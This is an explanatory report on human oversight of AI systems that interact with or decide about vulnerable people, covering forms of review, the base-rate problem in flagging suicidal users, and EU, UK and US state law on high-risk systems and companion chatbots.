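# Human oversight of AI systems used with vulnerable people: when it is required and whether it works

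## What human oversight means and who counts as vulnerable

Human oversight of an AI system means that a named person can understand, check, correct or stop what the system does. Researchers studied people who supervise machines in aviation, nuclear power and factories long before the current generation of AI. The subject has become more pressing because companies and public bodies now use AI to talk to, assess and make decisions about vulnerable people. People are vulnerable when a service can harm them more easily, or when they can do less to protect themselves, because of age, health, disability, crisis, poverty or dependence. Vulnerability can be temporary. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe.

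A woman whose husband died six weeks ago, and who has not slept, might tell a chatbot at two in the morning that she cannot see the point of going on. A clinician working for the company could read the chatbot's answer before she sees it, or read the whole exchange the next morning. Software could flag her message for a human reviewer. A manager might have to approve any call to the police or a relative. If the company closes her account, she could ask a person to reconsider. A service may have all of these people or none of them. OpenAI trains its models to direct users in her position to crisis helplines, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), so the first person she reaches may be a helpline worker with no connection to the chatbot.

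Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, analysed over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. They found that questions about emotional wellbeing and personal symptoms make up a larger share in the evening and at night, when most health services are hardest to reach. The figures don't show how many of these people are in danger, but a review team that works only office hours would be away when such questions make up the largest share.

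### Groups and situations

Vulnerability has two main senses. In the first, people are vulnerable because they belong to a group, such as children or people with dementia. A company can often find out that a user belongs to such a group before any conversation starts, and for some risks this is the only warning. For example, a chatbot may shape what a child expects of relationships before the child can question its influence, and the chat might not show that this is happening.

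In the other sense, vulnerability is a situation anyone can fall into. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, takes this view in its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers*. The guidance defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm takes too little care, and it treats vulnerability as a spectrum of risk. It names four drivers of vulnerability: health, life events, resilience (the ability to withstand a financial or emotional shock) and capability, such as literacy or confidence with money. *Vulnerability characteristics and drivers*, a guide from the charity Child Poverty Action Group, lists bereavement, job loss and relationship breakdown among the life events.

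The FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025) estimates that 26.4 million adults in the United Kingdom, or 49%, had at least one such characteristic in May 2024, as reported by Regulation Tomorrow (2025), a legal news site. A rule that sent every vulnerable customer to a human would therefore cover about half the adult population, which is a good reason to tie oversight to something narrower, such as a message about suicide or the refusal of a benefit.

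Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that membership of a vulnerable group should raise the level of protection but should not be the only trigger, meaning the event or signal that brings a human into a case. They point out that no list of groups is ever complete, and that one person can belong to several groups whose rules conflict. Their example is a 78-year-old user who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse, where the rules for older people, the chronically ill and the isolated may all differ. People also move in and out of vulnerability, and someone who was coping may no longer be after a diagnosis or a divorce. Xu and colleagues want designers to look instead at the user's condition, the content of the exchange, the relationship that is forming and the product around it. They sort the resulting situations into physical, emotional, cognitive,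 autonomy and relational ones.

Their argument is philosophical, but it has some experimental support. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested several chatbots in conversations with simulated users who had various psychological vulnerabilities. The chatbots behaved more worryingly with these users than with simulated healthy adults, and the size of the difference depended on what the user wanted from the conversation. The combination of person and purpose therefore mattered, which is roughly what Xu and colleagues would predict. However, the users were simulated, and the approach only works where there is a conversation to examine. A system that scores benefit claims from a form has far less information to use.

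### Why situations are hard to detect

Software can read a customer's date of birth from a record, but it usually has to infer a bereavement from ambiguous signs. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a pattern of heavy daily use, personal conversation and requests for emotional support that is associated with high loneliness and little socialising, and suggests that platforms might use such behaviour to recognise vulnerable users. Because this is only an association, a user can fit the pattern without being in danger, and someone in great danger may write only three flat sentences. The person at risk may also not be the user. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that in about one in seven of the Copilot conversations on symptoms or conditions, the user was asking about someone else, such as a child or an ageing parent.

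Many vulnerable people also don't tell firms about their circumstances. In the FCA's research, published as *Vulnerable customers encouraged to open up to firms* (2025), only 42% of vulnerable customers said they had told a financial firm. As reasons for not doing so, 37% cited embarrassment, 24% did not want different treatment, 23% feared a worse deal and 19% did not know the firm would help. A survey by the company Smart Money People found that a higher share, 68%, had not told a firm, and that the most common reason was believing it would change nothing. Some of the fear has a basis, since 13% of those who did disclose said their treatment got worse. But 58% of those in the FCA's research who had told their firm said it acted to provide the support they needed.

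These figures can't be applied directly to chatbots, because people may tell a chatbot things they would never tell a bank. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real chatbot conversations, describes users who faced addiction, abuse and financial crisis at the same time, some of whom said they could not tell their care providers how bad things were. In such cases the company has a written record on its servers, but whether a person reads it depends on the form of oversight.

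### Four forms of oversight

Many authors write about a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they mean different things by these terms. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a clearer test based on what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a gate if nothing can take effect without them, as when a manager must approve a decision, and a switch if the process continues unless they step in, as when a manager has ten minutes to veto it. Baum and Laux would reserve the word "oversight" for the switch, because the person at the gate is part of the process that needs overseeing, but much European legal writing uses the word for both.

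**Full review** means that a person reads every output, before or soon after it reaches the user. It can catch a harmful reply that no software recognised as harmful. A clinician who reads the reply to the bereaved woman before it is sent can stop it. One who reads it at nine in the morning can telephone her and have the system changed, but she has already had the reply. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors review afterwards, reading records of students' chats with an AI system and giving feedback on its answers. Full review cannot catch what the user never wrote. A reviewer who reads messages one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over weeks because, as Xu and colleagues stress, each message in a damaging relationship may look kind and sensible by itself.

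**Selective review** means that people read only the cases that software, a rule or a random draw selects. This makes review manageable for services with millions of users, and it can find a rare emergency among many ordinary conversations. Reviewers cannot find and correct the filter's mistakes in the cases it leaves out unless they also read some chosen at random.

The filter is difficult partly because of arithmetic. It can flag someone who does not need help (a false alarm) or fail to flag someone who does (a missed case). The number of each depends on the software's accuracy and on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among all the cases screened. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. It warned that such figures are hard to measure and may change.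 They also leave out anyone who gives no explicit sign. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of true cases that the software flags and *f* the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake, then the share of flags that are correct is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*). The table applies this formula to a million users, 1,500 of whom need attention, using two accuracy settings invented for illustration.

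| Setting of the filter | True cases flagged | Missed cases | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive (*c* = 90%, *f* = 1%) | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Strict (*c* = 60%, *f* = 0.1%) | 900 | 600 | about 1,000 | 47% |

With the sensitive setting, a reviewer who spent five minutes on each flag would need about 945 hours to review one week's flags, and seven in eight would be false alarms. The strict setting cuts the review time to under 160 hours but misses 600 people. Better software improves both rows, but when the condition is rare, even a small error rate among people without it produces many false alarms. OpenAI makes the same point about a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

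**Sign-off** means that a decision takes effect only after a person approves it. It suits single, weighty acts, such as calling the police or stopping a payment, and can catch a mistake before it harms anyone. It cannot catch a failure to act, because if the software never proposes a call for help, nobody has anything to approve. People who sign off are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, which experiments have found even in experienced radiologists. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, concludes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a decision is in effect automated when the person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it.

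**Appeal after the fact** means that a person reconsiders a decision because someone affected by it objects. The objector can supply facts that the system never had, which none of the other forms of oversight guarantees. EU data protection law gives people a right to human review of some wholly automated decisions, according to Inside Privacy. But an appeal comes after the payment has stopped or the account has closed, which is too late for someone who needs help immediately. It also helps only people who know about the decision, understand that they can contest it and have the strength to do so. Vulnerable people are less likely to meet all three conditions.

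Organisations can combine these forms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends general monitoring for most cases and individual approval for those above a certain value or involving a vulnerable population. The recommendation is sensible, but it depends on the organisation knowing who is vulnerable.

### Five questions about any arrangement

To judge whether a form of oversight works, one needs to know not just its name but what triggers a person's involvement, who that person is, what training they have, how much time they have for each case, what they are allowed to do, and who audits them.

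The trigger might be a word, a software score, a random draw or the user's own request, and each will select different people. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes overseers who are experts in the field, and can judge whether an answer is right, from specialists trained to detect AI failures. A psychiatrist may see the risk in a message but not know how the model tends to go wrong. More overseers do not always help. Gaube and colleagues worked through an example from hiring and found that two formally designated overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other.

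Human overseers often lack the time and authority they are supposed to have. Poland's employment services used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support each would get. Advisers could override the algorithm (make a different decision from the one it proposed), but according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debt notices against welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to check the notices, but management set targets that rewarded them for the number they sent out.

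The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) sets out practical requirements to address such failures. Overseers should train on known failures, have a maximum workload per shift and rest after emotionally demanding decisions. They should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal and have a set route for escalating cases to someone with more authority. For audits, the checklist proposes recording every override, sampling a fixed share of decisions (10%, for example) and planting artificial errors to see whether overseers notice them. The planted errors are especially useful because a low override rate may mean that the system is good or that nobody is checking it, and an auditor cannot tell which from the rate alone. The checklist is a self-assessment for EU institutions, and an institution could meet every item without showing that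 harm had fallen.

### Reasons and objections

People who want humans involved in these systems give four main reasons. A person can consider context, such as a hardship the form has no box for. A named person can be accountable for what happens. Out of respect, anyone facing a grave decision should have a person who will listen to them. And a person can correct the system's errors.

The objections to human oversight are also varied. Poor oversight gives false assurance. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Human review costs money and causes delay, sometimes in an emergency. It also reduces users' privacy, since a stranger may read messages they thought nobody would see. Users may also lose access to help if a company that cannot staff the reviews refuses to discuss painful subjects. Xu and colleagues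 expect that users would then move to services with fewer safeguards.

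## European law: which systems need a human overseer

In the European Union, whether an AI system must have a human overseer depends mainly on what the system is for, and much less on who uses it or what condition they are in. The main law, the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), requires human oversight of systems it classes as "high-risk". An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions in which no person takes part. Adding a person can therefore take a decision out of the GDPR's restriction, but it can't by itself take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk category.

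### What overseers must be able to do

The AI Act divides responsibility between the company that builds a system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text that includes the amendments of July 2026, sets out the provider's duties. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a weaker requirement than enabling them to resist the bias, and only experiments can show whether people who know about it do resist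 it.

Article 14 gives overseers these powers but doesn't require them to look at any particular case, even before an authority refuses someone sickness benefit. It mostly requires what Baum and Laux call a switch, because the output can take effect unless someone steps in. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where the deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

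The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a system on the Act's list makes or helps make decisions about them.

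The requirement that overseers have authority would have mattered to Poland's employment advisers, because some of their managers forbade overrides. But neither article limits workload by setting a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases, and neither requires anyone to sample decisions or plant artificial errors, both of which the EDPS checklist recommends. A council could give a well-trained officer ninety seconds per case without breaking any explicit limit, though a regulator might argue that nobody can oversee a system effectively at that speed.

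Some deployers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, under Article 27. According to *Obligations on deployers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use high-risk systems to score credit or to price life and health insurance. They must describe whom the system will affect, the specific risks, the arrangements for human oversight and what they will do if harm occurs. They therefore have to decide who the overseers are before they start using the system, but they don't have to show that those overseers catch errors.

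Two other provisions of the Act deal directly with vulnerable people. One, Article 9, requires the provider of a high-risk system to consider whether it is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, as appropriate, on other vulnerable groups. A provider whose system is not high-risk has no such duty, even if many children use it.

Article 5 applies to AI systems of every kind and has been in force since February 2025. It bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban applies even if the effect is unintended. Its grounds for vulnerability are narrower than the four drivers that Britain's FCA uses. For example, they may not cover someone recently bereaved, since it isn't obvious that grief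 counts as a social situation. Because Article 5 only prohibits certain systems, a company can comply without having anyone watch what its system does.

### The uses on the list

A system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas. The area most relevant to vulnerable people is access to essential services, which covers four uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not.

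| Listed use | Examples that are high-risk | Examples that are outside the listed use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public benefits and services | Recommending whether to grant unemployment benefit; prioritising home-care hours; flagging sickness-benefit claims for possible fraud | Identifying people who need preventive care, if the results don't affect their access to it |
| Creditworthiness | Scoring an applicant for a mortgage or consumer loan | Detecting financial fraud; monitoring existing loans for signs of distress |
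| Life and health insurance | Assessing an applicant's risk; setting the premium | Checking whether a health claim is valid and how much to pay |
| Emergencies | Ranking patients in an emergency department; sorting messages to a mental health crisis service | Transcribing emergency calls; scheduling medical appointments |

Some of these exclusions are hard to justify by the danger to the person concerned. Someone who is ill may have more to lose when an insurer rejects a claim than when it sets a premium, yet only software that sets premiums is on the list. The European Commission accepts that claims software might affect how a person benefits from their insurance, but excludes it because handling a claim is a different activity from assessing risk or setting a price.

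The Commission firmly holds that human involvement does not affect whether a use is listed. Its example is software that flags benefit applications for a case handler to investigate. The handler decides whether the claim is fraudulent, but the system is high-risk because the flag has already exposed the applicant to scrutiny and possibly a delayed payment. Software that analyses emergency calls and advises the person answering them is also high-risk.

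Providers can exempt systems that do minor tasks. Article 6(3) covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, polish work that a person has already finished, check past decisions for unusual patterns or prepare material for an assessment. A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their health, finances or reliability, can never be exempted. The provider decides whether a system qualifies, subject to supervision by the authorities.

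One of the Commission's examples shows a weakness in the exemption. A tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler, who then grants or refuses healthcare benefits, is exempt because it only summarises and because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports. In a busy office, the handler may read only the summary, and then won't notice if it leaves out a sentence that would have won the claim. The Commission assumes that the handler will read the reports carefully, but Article 14 doesn't apply to an exempt tool, so the Act doesn't require anyone to train the handler or give them the authority to stop using it.

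### When the duties begin

None of the AI Act's duties on human oversight apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, but the EU postponed them in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that this law, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The European Commission gives the same dates.

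Many people will wait longer for oversight because systems already in service when the rules start to apply must comply only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that installs a tool in 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could run it for almost three years without the oversight that Articles 14 and 26 describe. A bank that keeps using an old credit-scoring system without significant design changes has no final deadline.

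Organisations preparing for these dates have only provisional guidance. The Commission published non-binding draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The draft covers only which systems are high-risk, and the Commission has promised separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published its own guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*.

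### Decisions without a person

The GDPR already applies, and it does not depend on a list of uses. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR gives the refusal of an online credit application as an example.

An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards. A recital (an explanatory passage that guides interpretation) adds that such decisions should not concern a child.

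How widely the rule applies depends on the meaning of "solely". An organisation could have a clerk approve whatever the software proposes and claim that a person had decided, or it could divide the work so that one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with the second arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved.

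A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse took no action against the agency, and OQ went to court.

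The German court saw that she might be unable to get the information that the GDPR guarantees to people subject to automated decisions. If the lender alone made the decision, SCHUFA would not have to give her that information. The lender would have to, but could not, because SCHUFA had never told the lender how it calculated scores. So the court asked the CJEU whether the score could itself count as an automated decision.

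The CJEU held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The CJEU relied on the German court's account of lenders' practice, which was to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low, according to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023). Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the CJEU also treated Article 22 as a ban in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

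This reasoning depends on what people do with a score, not on their job titles. If a bank employee could lend to someone with a low score but almost never does, the employee's presence does not make the score harmless. However, the ruling sets no threshold. A lender that rejected 95% of low scorers would probably be drawing strongly on the score, while one that rejected 60% after reading each file might not be. A borrower cannot know which kind of lender she is dealing with. The ruling also didn't settle OQ's case. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the German court to decide whether national law allowed this kind of scoring. By then, more than five years had passed since her complaint.

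### The British test

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. An organisation can now make many significant decisions without human involvement if it tells the people affected, lets them make representations, offers human intervention and allows them to contest the result. In practice, this often means that a person considers the case only on appeal, and vulnerable people are less likely to appeal.

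The new articles apply when a significant decision involves "no meaningful human involvement", a phrase Parliament left mostly undefined. The only pointer in the parallel provision for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), is that anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is defining the rest in guidance and published a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. In *AI and recruitment*, Edwin Coe expects a final version later this year, with a statutory code of practice to follow.

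The ICO has looked most closely at recruitment, where employers must ensure that human involvement is active and genuine, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. A person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome, so reviewing a rejection only after the applicant has received it doesn't count. Many organisations seem unsure what qualifies, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that they apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

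The test also gives organisations a reason to describe a cursory check as meaningful. If the human involvement is meaningful, the safeguards in the new articles do not apply, including the right to contest the decision. The EU's version of Article 22 creates the same incentive, although the SCHUFA judgment makes that claim harder to defend.

British data protection law still sets stricter limits on automated decisions that use special category data, as Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* points out. This data includes health information, so people have more protection when a decision uses a record of their depression. Redundancy, debt, divorce and poor literacy are not special categories, so of the FCA's four drivers of vulnerability, only health reliably triggers the stricter limits.

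### Three systems compared

Suppose a city in the EU buys a tool that reads applications for sickness benefit and recommends approval or refusal to a case handler. The tool is clearly high-risk under the AI Act, even with a handler involved. It profiles applicants by evaluating their health and finances, so the exemption for minor tasks doesn't apply. The provider must design the tool so that people can oversee it. The city must assess the effect on rights, appoint competent overseers with real authority and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The GDPR may also apply. If handlers follow nearly every recommendation to refuse, an applicant could cite SCHUFA to argue that the recommendation was the decision. A British city would be subject to the test of meaningful involvement but not to the AI Act's separate duty to appoint overseers.

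Suppose a credit agency scores a man who missed payments after losing his job, and a lender uses the score to refuse him a mortgage. According to the European Commission, the scoring system is high-risk even if another company uses the score. The agency runs the system, so it must appoint the overseers. They may understand the model well but know nothing about the man, who will probably speak only to the lender. Under SCHUFA, if the lender draws strongly on the score, the agency is making an automated decision, which is lawful only under one of the three exceptions. He can then ask the agency for meaningful information about how it scored him. He would have less protection if he wanted a loan for a holiday, because the Commission doesn't count leisure loans as an essential service.

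The third system is a companion chatbot, a product designed for friendship or emotional support, which the bereaved woman from the opening section types to every night. Companionship is not on the list of high-risk uses, and the European Commission confirms that language-based companions are not specifically classified as high-risk, so Articles 9, 14 and 26 do not apply. Article 22 of the GDPR is unlikely to apply either, because a chatbot's reply is not normally a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The company must tell her that she is talking to a machine and must not exploit her vulnerability in the ways Article 5 of the AI Act bans. Neither rule requires the company to have a person read what she writes, or to have someone available if its software detects danger.

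Small changes to the product would alter the result. If the chatbot inferred sadness from her voice, it could become an emotion recognition system, which is a listed use because it draws conclusions from biometric data. A chatbot that inferred sadness from her typed messages would not count as one, because typed words are not biometric data. If an emergency mental health service used a chatbot to sort her messages by urgency, that chatbot would be high-risk. A chatbot that its maker sold as a treatment for depression might also count as a medical device, with duties that apply from August 2028.

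In the European Commission's view, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude the listed uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. A general-purpose chatbot might therefore be high-risk because people could use it to assess benefit claims. That classification might still do little for someone who confides in the chatbot. In its discussion of credit scores, the Commission says that the compliance check should cover only a system's high-risk purpose. If the same approach applies to chatbots, the provider would need to support human oversight of benefit assessments but not of conversations about grief.

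### For and against a list

The European Commission defends the closed list as keeping the rules targeted and proportionate and sparing most AI systems an unnecessary burden. *Essential Services Spotlight*, from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, similarly describes rules that impose duties only where the risk to fundamental rights is most acute. A list also lets a provider work out before launch whether it must build in a stop button and write instructions for overseers, and a regulator can check the provider's answer against the product's documents and advertising. A duty that began whenever a vulnerable person used a product would be far harder to apply, and it might push companies to collect sensitive information about all their users to find out who is vulnerable.

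These are good reasons to use a list for decisions about benefits, loans and ambulances. In those cases a system's purpose is a fair guide to its danger, because anyone who depends on a benefit can suffer if software wrongly refuses it. Purpose is a much poorer guide for conversational products. A companion chatbot may be harmless to most of its users but dangerous to a few, and the danger to any one user can change from one month to the next. Xu and colleagues' argument that protection should follow the user's situation counts against any law based only on what the maker intended. The treatment of emotion recognition makes the problem worse. The Commission has reasons to distrust software that claims to read emotions, since it is intrusive and often unreliable. But as a result, a company that analyses voices to notice distress takes on the duties of a high-risk provider, including human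 oversight, while a competitor that never checks for distress avoids them.

The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses without new legislation. In doing so, it must consider, among other factors, whether the people at risk are in a vulnerable position, for example because of their age or their economic or social circumstances. But under Article 7 it can add a use only within the eight areas already in Annex III. These range from biometrics and critical infrastructure to policing, migration and the courts, and companionship doesn't fit easily into any of them. The Commission could try to present emotional support as an essential service. If that failed, the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to amend the Act to require a human overseer for companion chatbots.

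## US state laws on AI therapy and companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are a main target of new AI laws in several American states, though the EU's AI Act largely leaves them alone. The states' methods differ considerably. Illinois reserves therapy for licensed professionals and restricts how they may use software. This guarantees that a qualified person takes part, but only by keeping the software out of the conversation. New York and California let chatbots discuss almost anything with adults but require a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. Other laws and bills limit what chatbots may offer children or bar children from using companion chatbots.

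### Therapy reserved for professionals

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. The governor signed it on 4 August 2025 and it took effect immediately, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025).

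Professionals may still use AI for support work, such as scheduling appointments, processing insurance claims, preparing therapy notes and looking for trends in anonymised data, as long as they take full responsibility for what it produces. Before a therapist uses AI to help with a recorded or transcribed session, the client must agree in writing, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. Professionals may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan, but the professional must review and approve it.

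The rule on treatment plans is a form of sign-off, and as usual with sign-off, the review can be cursory. The Act sets no minimum time for it and doesn't require anyone to record how often therapists change a draft. The ban on therapeutic conversation is much stricter, because it would apply even if clinicians read every message, as they did with the chatbot Therabot. Illinois's ban on detecting mental states could also hinder oversight. It arguably forbids software that searches clients' messages for signs of suicidal thinking so that a therapist can read those first, even though such software might bring a human in sooner.

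Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation sets the amount after a hearing, based on the harm done and the circumstances. The department can investigate suspected violations, but the Act requires no regular reports or audits.

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, so its reach depends heavily on how a company presents its product. A chatbot advertised as a therapist clearly falls under the Act, but the maker of a general chatbot can argue that the product offers no therapy, even if the bereaved woman from the opening section confides in it every night.

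Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, also from 2025, resembles the Illinois law but addresses developers more directly. It bars them from claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental health care and from offering a system programmed to provide it. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $15,000. The law also limits therapists' use of AI to administrative tasks.

Utah allows therapy-like chatbots but regulates them under House Bill 452 (2025). The law requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is AI, restricts advertising in conversations and bars companies from selling what users tell the chatbot, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation. A company can gain a legal defence by filing a policy with the state which shows, among other things, that licensed therapists helped to develop and review the chatbot. This rewards companies for involving professionals in building the product,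 but a therapist who reviewed a chatbot won't know what it later tells a user.

### A protocol for suicidal users

*New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), the first state law specifically on chatbots, took effect in November 2025. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The law applies to "AI companions", which it defines as systems that remember earlier conversations to personalise later ones, ask emotional questions without being prompted, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to be covered, so a company might escape the law by stopping its chatbot from asking unprompted questions about feelings, even if users go on confiding in it.

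The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) mainly requires a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline. The law protects users of all ages. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 per day for violations, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

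California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) also requires a protocol and a crisis referral. Operators must publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Neither law requires a person to read anything. New York's law names only detection and referral, although a court might decide that reasonable efforts to "address" suicidal thoughts involve more than giving a telephone number. If the software classifies the bereaved woman's message as suicidal, it shows her a hotline number. If it classifies the message as tiredness, nothing happens, and nobody at the company has to find out. OpenAI's self-harm alerts go further than either law requires, because people decide what to do about the conversations that software flags.

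California's reports will do little to reveal such missed cases. Operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued, but a rise in that number could mean that more users were in danger, that detection had improved or that the filter was raising more false alarms. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, and to undergo regular audits by an independent third party. The enacted law still requires operators to measure suicidal ideation using "evidence-based methods" but does not require audits.

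### Which chatbots the laws reach

According to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a survey by a commission of Virginia's legislature, 34 states considered around 100 chatbot bills this year, and 16 of the bills had become law by the end of July. Several states, including Colorado, Georgia, Oregon and Washington, modelled their proposals on SB 243. Most of the proposals include disclosures, crisis referrals, extra rules for minors and enforcement by the attorney general. They also share a long list of exemptions, and JCOTS reports concerns that these may exclude the mainstream chatbots.

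Whether these laws cover a general-purpose chatbot can depend on a single word in an exemption. California's SB 243 exempts a bot used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, which would be hard to claim for ChatGPT. New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, which a company could plausibly claim for a general chatbot.

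According to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), Colorado's law exempts 12 categories, including products designed mainly for developers or researchers, products marketed for business productivity and chatbots within search engines. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told NPR that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude could claim exemption, and that Gemini could do so as part of a search engine. An anonymous source said Google had worked on the bill with the nonprofit that helped write it. Sean Camacho, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the exemptions as necessary for ordinary commercial uses, such as a chatbot for an insurer or a theme park.

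Camacho has a point about theme parks, but the exemptions could be narrower. JCOTS finds no meaningful policy distinction between products sold as companions and general chatbots that people use for companionship, because the technology and design they share create the risks. It suggests exempting a product if its operator has demonstrated adequate safeguards, or if its design limits the risk, for example by preventing long sessions or keeping no memory between them. A theme park's chatbot could easily qualify under that test, but a general assistant that remembers its users could not.

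### Stricter rules for children

Much of the new law concerns minors. In December 2025, the White House issued an executive order discouraging states from passing burdensome AI laws, but it made an exception for child safety. JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors as a result. The bereaved woman gains little from these laws because she is an adult.

California went furthest when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that his parents are suing OpenAI and that the company publicly supported the bill.

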